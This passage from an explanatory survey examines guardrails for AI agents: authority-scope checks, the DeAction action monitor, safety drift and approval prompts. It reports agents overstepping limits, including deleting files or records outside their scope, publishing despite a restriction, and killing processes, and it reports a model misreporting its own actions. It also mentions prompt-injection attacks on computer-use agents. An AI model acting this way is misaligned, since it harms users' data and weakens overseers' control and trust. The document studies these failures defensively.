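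Software errors can loosen a limit, too. The age-aware system treated a reply without a recognisable number as "no hands". Its monitor also started with the verdict "object", so the stop meant for a missing verdict could never trigger. The system measured a verdict's age from when the model finished its answer, not from when the camera took the picture, so every verdict was older than recorded. All three errors leave the region too small. The design has one sound safeguard against them. Engineers set a minimum and a maximum for the person-dependent part of the margin in advance, and no verdict can push it outside that range.

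Tightening the boundary is safer, but it can keep the system from finishing its task. In the same experiments, a rule that always assumed a person was there kept the arm still while the box was nearby, so when the box stayed, the arm never delivered its load. Stopping can also be dangerous, as with the hot pan.

Suddenly tightening the boundary can also put the robot outside the safe set although nothing has moved. If a new verdict increases the radius of the point robot's obstacle from 0.5 to 1.1 metres, h drops from 0.75 to −0.21, and the robot has to retreat, possibly towards something else. If the radius instead grows at 0.1 metres per second, the filter can treat the growth like an approaching obstacle, and the speed cap falls only from 0.375 to 0.325 metres per second. The robot then reacts smoothly, but the radius takes six seconds to reach 1.1 metres. If the new verdict was "person",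 the region is too small until then.

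## Agents that act through software

Suppose a user tells a software agent to delete old drafts and duplicates from the Harbour project folder. The agent works through tool calls, and its file tool can reach every folder on the user's account. The agent's authority scope is narrower, because the user asked for deletions in that folder only.

For twenty steps the agent deletes drafts in the Harbour folder. Then it finds a picture there that is identical to one in a shared folder, and it describes the task in its working notes as "remove duplicates of project files", no longer mentioning the Harbour folder. Ten steps later it proposes to delete the shared copy, which another project still uses. Nobody attacked the agent, and each step looks reasonable given the one before.

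### No nearest safe deletion

Replacing an unsafe action with the nearest permitted one works for a robot arm because its motions vary continuously. Deleting a file is all or nothing, and deleting one that is a folder outside the boundary is no safer than deleting one on another disk. The margin h is therefore effectively binary, so the layer can't use it to tell in which direction to correct the action.

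A control barrier function slows a robot arm as it nears an obstacle, but a software agent can go from thirty harmless deletions to a damaging one in a single call, without warning. Any early sign of trouble has to come from the history of the run, such as the shortened note.

The layer can therefore allow the call, block it, ask a person, or replace it with a prepared operation. For the shared picture, a sensible replacement is to move the file to a recycling folder for a month, so that it can be restored if deleting it was a mistake. There is no comparable way to undo a payment or an email that has already gone out.

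Calls that cover many objects are a partial exception. If the agent asks to delete 40 files and 37 of them are in the Harbour folder, the layer can cut the call down to those 37. But some operations only work as a whole. If a script renames a file and updates every document that refers to it, blocking half the updates leaves broken references.

In other ways the layer's job is easier than on a robot. Files usually stay where they are during a check, so a delay of several seconds is annoying but not dangerous. Many tool calls also name the operation and the object it acts on. The main exception is an agent that operates a computer through the screen. Its output may be a click at certain coordinates, and the layer then has to determine which button is there.

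### Serving the task and staying in scope

Two separate tests apply to the tidying agent: whether an action serves the user's task and whether it stays within the authority scope.

| Proposed deletion | Serves the task | Within the authority scope |
|---|---|---|
| An old draft in the Harbour folder | Yes | Yes |
| The shared copy of a duplicate picture | Arguably | No |
| The only copy of Harbour's survey data | No | Yes |
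| Another project's invoices | No | No |

A layer that checks only permissions would let the agent delete the survey data, and one that checks only relevance might let it delete the shared picture, because the user asked it to remove duplicates.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the task test as a function

H_a(a_t, Tr_(t−1), o₀)

where a_t is the proposed action, Tr_(t−1) is everything the agent has done and observed so far, and o₀ is the objective in the user's request. The function returns 1 if the action serves the objective and 0 if it doesn't. A companion function, H_Tr, judges the run as a whole. Their example is a cooking assistant that has to find a recipe and order the ingredients. The recipe recommends a particular brand of pan, and the assistant puts a new skillet in the shopping cart. No outside instruction told it to buy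 cookware, so the purchase is a case of the agent widening its own task.

These functions specify what information a layer would need. Siu and colleagues expect real systems to approximate them, for instance by using a language model as a judge.

The authority test is simpler to write down. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, express it as

auth(a) ⊆ A

where auth(a) is the authority that action a exercises and A is the authority the user granted. The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also contained in A. They point out that two runs can complete the same task and differ only in whether the agent used a tool limited to one folder or a tool that covers the whole account. A score that records only whether the agent complied or refused can't tell these runs apart, since the task succeeded both times.

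Siu and colleagues add a test of where an instruction came from. In another of their examples, the text of a recipe includes an instruction about which of the user's payment methods to use. Paying serves the task, but they class the purchase as a violation because the choice of card should not come from a website. Their combined formula, however, would allow the purchase, because it permits an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task. Without that exception, the assistant could not follow a recipe at all. A workable layer would have to separate the instructions that a document may give, such as an oven temperature, from choices that belong to the user.

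An action can serve the user and break no permission, yet still be wrong for the agent taking it. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) compare an agent's behaviour with the purpose for which an organisation deployed it. For example, a company's expense-claims agent with access to a user's photographs could tidy them on request, but that isn't its job. They condense company policy, the agent's role and its configuration into a structured profile, which a guard then consults.

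They tested this on 887 generated samples covering 35 agents. The guard had to sort each interaction into one of four classes, one of which was harmless requests outside the agent's function. On that class, the guard's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found, was 8% with the raw policies and configuration and 76% with the profile. Both contained the same information, so the gain came from stating the boundary in a usable form. The test only covers sorting requests before the agent acts, which is easier than catching drift many steps into a task.

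### Checking each action before it runs

Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, combine the tests into one label. By their definition, an action is aligned if it meets three conditions:

- The agent takes it to follow the user's instruction and not some other directive.
- It has no unauthorised or undesired consequences.
- One can reasonably see it as contributing to the user's task, directly or indirectly.

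An action that breaks any of these conditions is misaligned. An action can be aligned even if it is a poor choice. For example, an agent that opens the wrong menu while looking for a setting is inefficient, but it is still trying to do the task.

The researchers collected 558 runs of agents that operate a computer through the screen. Three annotators labelled each of 2,264 actions, with close agreement, and found 1,000 of them misaligned. Of these, 562 came from attacks, in which the agent obeyed malicious text on a page. Of the other 438, which arose without an attacker, 210 were harmful mistakes and 228 were harmless but irrelevant.

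Harmful mistakes are rare in normal runs, so Ning and colleagues created more. A language model chose a type of mishap, such as deleting a file, and adapted it to the task. An agent then carried out the mishap as a separate job, and the researchers inserted those actions into an ordinary run. The inserted mishap has a clear start and end, unlike the tidying agent's error, which built up over thirty steps of the agent's own notes. A detector may therefore perform worse on real drift than these figures indicate.

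The DeAction guardrail checks every action before the computer executes it. A language model first checks quickly whether the action is an obvious step in the task. If it isn't, a longer analysis checks for planted instructions, determines what the click or keystroke would do, predicts the consequences and compares them with the user's request. When DeAction flags an action, it sends the reasons back to the agent, which proposes another action.

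With its best underlying model, DeAction found 76.8% of the misaligned actions, and 89.9% of its alarms were correct. Two earlier methods found nearly as many, but around four in ten of their alarms were false. Attacks were the easiest category to detect, so DeAction must have found fewer than 76.8% of the misaligned actions that occurred without an attack.

False alarms also look rarer in this dataset than they would in use, since 44% of its actions are misaligned. The published figures imply that DeAction wrongly flagged about 7% of the aligned actions. With the same error rates, if only one action in a hundred were misaligned, 10,000 actions would produce about 77 correct alarms and nearly 680 false ones, so about nine in ten alarms would be false.

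DeAction can tolerate some of these errors because an alarm doesn't end the task. In live tests it flagged 16% of steps, and in 78% of those cases the agent then proposed an action that DeAction itself classified as acceptable. On ordinary computer tasks without attacks, one agent's success rate fell from 42.9% to 40.7%, another's rose from 26.0% to 30.7%, and a third's barely changed. The checks took 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds per step, or about a quarter of the time.

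So the layer does little harm to ordinary work. It is unknown how much damage it prevents during that work, because the tests without attacks counted only finished tasks. The reduction of over 90% that Ning and colleagues report applies to successful attacks.

### Restrictions that fade

A check on single actions takes the user's restriction as given. Over a long run, the agent itself may stop acting on it.

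In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave seven language models access to a small database through tools that read files, write files and run code. One request was to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Four of the models refused in words and then called tools anyway. In the run the paper describes, the model called the request unethical and illegal, read the database several times, and finally tried to run code to delete the record.

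Yu and colleagues call this safety drift and attribute it to how the program around the model is structured. The program treats a refusal as ordinary text rather than a decision to stop, so it calls the model again with the task still open. Each call gives the model another chance to make progress on the task. It might first read a file, which looks harmless, and then delete the record in the next step.

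Their observations are narrower than this account. Each model attempted the task once, with at most ten turns, and the models were older ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Any tool call counted as a failure, so a model that only opened the file scored the same as one that tried to delete the record. The main measurement shows that a model's words and actions disagreed at some point in a run, but not that its restraint weakened as the run went on. Ten turns would be too few to establish that for an agent that works for hours.

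The remedy is a proposal. Yu and colleagues describe a supervision layer between the model and its tools that has three functions:

- It compares each tool call with the restrictions the model has already stated, and intercepts a call that contradicts them.
- It keeps its own record of what the tools have done, so that it can detect an agent that repeats itself without progress. In one harmless task, a model computed an average correctly and then recomputed it until its turns ran out.
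- It can end the run.

Nobody has run this layer with a live agent. The researchers replayed saved logs through a detection program, which flagged every drifting run before its first change to a file. This is weak evidence, because the program reused their logic for scoring the runs and could have raised a false alarm on only one legitimate task.

The tidying agent shows a problem with the first function. At step 1, the agent might state that it will delete files only in the Harbour folder. By step 20, its notes describe a broader task, and the deletion at step 31 is consistent with those notes. A consistency check protects the shared picture only if it uses the original restriction. DeAction does this well by giving each check the user's own instruction and short summaries of the steps since then. In its tests, these summaries worked better than the full series of screenshots.

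The most relevant evidence on long runs comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes the company's limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, but it published no figures. Copty and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which agents under pressure kept to their goals less well over long runs, and picked up such drift from other agents' records.

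In one of OpenAI's cases, a user told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack. The task was a public benchmark whose instructions were to submit results on GitHub. The model followed those instructions and published the results on GitHub, despite a restriction on outside access. Earlier models had given up at that restriction. The conflicting instruction was ordinary documentation that nobody had planted, and it would have been correct for any other participant.

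OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole run. The company reasoned that each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. If the monitor detects signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. In one miss, some file searches had hung, and the model responded with a command to stop every process it had permission to stop. The command, which timed out, served the task and was within the model's permissions, but those permissions allowed far more than the task required.

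The company that built the model reported these results without giving counts, and a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour. But the system is in real use, while the supervision layer of Yu and colleagues is only a proposal.

### The case for enforcement outside the model

A much simpler program would have saved the shared picture by storing the path of the Harbour folder and rejecting any deletion outside it. Such a program does not evaluate the agent's reasoning, so the notes at step 20 would not affect it.

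Li and Zhao argue that an agent's tool calls have to be checked between the model and its tools, by a program that has access to the grant of authority. The program can permit a call, narrow it or pass it to a person. A chatbot can learn from examples to refuse requests for harmful text, they reason, because such text is harmful whoever asked for it. But whether a deletion command is harmful depends on what authority has been granted, which isn't in the text the model reads. Training can therefore teach the model only surface cues that happen to accompany dangerous requests.

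Li and Zhao ran no new experiments and instead reinterpret three earlier studies. The most relevant one tested leading models under ordinary conditions, without attacks or special safety training. The best model picked the wrong skill for more than one request in three. The agents kept to the least authority they needed from start to finish in under 15% of requests, and they abstained in under 1.5% of cases. Li and Zhao's explanation is that a tool restricted to one folder requires the agent to specify the folder, while a tool for the whole account often requires nothing, so the broad tool is easier to call.

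Li and Zhao measured what happens when developers train a model to resist malicious instructions. The trained models failed at the first step on 47 to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for a model without this training. Li and Zhao conclude that this kind of training reduces ability without improving safety.

The argument's weak point is its premise that the grant is absent from what the model reads. That is sometimes true, but the user of the tidying agent named the folder in the first sentence, and a developer can list permissions in the agent's instructions. An agent that then deletes a shared file has failed to use information it had, and training may well reduce such failures. OpenAI reports that its long-running model stayed aligned through longer runs after being trained to remember instructions. OpenAI also states that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, stays within its authorised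 scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. SafeVLA's results with a simulated robot showed that safety training does not always reduce ability.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next model in the series, in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Rai (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests it also failed to report accurately what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe, but that it had become better at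 finishing tasks instead of stopping early.

No figures are public, so the size of the regression is unknown, but the case weakens the reply to Li and Zhao. Training can improve an agent's restraint, and the next round can reverse that improvement while making the agent more capable. A path check stays the same when the model changes. A layer that relies on the agent's inaccurate reports would inherit their errors, so it needs a record that comes from the tools.

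Li and Zhao are right about limits that somebody can state exactly, but they overstate the case against training. Their list of open problems shows how much an outside check leaves unsolved. Nobody has a general way to specify the grant for an open-ended task, or to decide how much of it a system may infer. It's also unclear how a grant should pass to other agents that the first one starts. And the check does not restrict actions inside the boundary, so the path rule that saves the shared picture would still let the agent delete Harbour's only survey data.

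An agent's permissions can also be too broad from the start. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) attribute the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production systems during a development task. The boundary was outside the model and would have enforced whatever limits were configured.

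### Asking a person, and how often

Wang and colleagues argue for human involvement because requests are imprecise and only the user knows some of the missing information. For example, it may not be written down anywhere whether someone still needs the shared picture. Even a more capable model couldn't infer this from the request, but the user might know at once. Wang and colleagues add that a written rule or an approval expresses the user's intent directly, while a language model acting as judge has to guess it.

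A survey of 21 production systems in April 2026 found that 16 let users configure the agent's scope, 15 ask for approval during the run and 14 accept written policies. None used a language model to check actions against the user's original request, as DeAction and similar research systems do, although OpenAI began using a similar monitor internally for long runs a little later. The survey relied on public documentation, so it could have missed undisclosed safeguards.

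Approval prompts can interrupt users dozens of times during a single request to restructure part of a program, once for each file change or command. Wang and colleagues argue that users then approve without reading, or click "always allow", which permanently widens the agent's scope. Only two of the 21 systems had any way to narrow it again. The argument is plausible, but Wang and colleagues did not study users, so how quickly people stop reading agents' prompts remains an open question.

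DeAction raises a false alarm on 7% of aligned actions. If it sent its alarms to the user instead of back to the agent, the user would get about 14 needless questions in a run of 200 steps. After dismissing those, the user would be less likely to take the question about the shared picture seriously. OpenAI faced the same trade-off. It made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less.

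An agent can reduce the number of approval requests by asking only about risky actions. For example, it could read a file in the project folder without asking but would need approval to run a command that changes system files. Another option is to predict the user's decisions, which a system cited by Wang and colleagues does with 85.1% accuracy. That is accurate enough to draft a policy for the user to edit but not to replace the user, because about one decision in seven would be wrong.

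They also suggest finding the ambiguities in a request before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about the task. For example, an agent could ask whether duplicates outside the Harbour folder count, which the original request left open. Here the question would probably not have come up that early, because the agent only found the shared copy at step 20. A path check could trigger the question when the agent first tried to delete something outside the folder. The user would then be asked only once, because the answer could cover the whole shared folder for the rest of the run.
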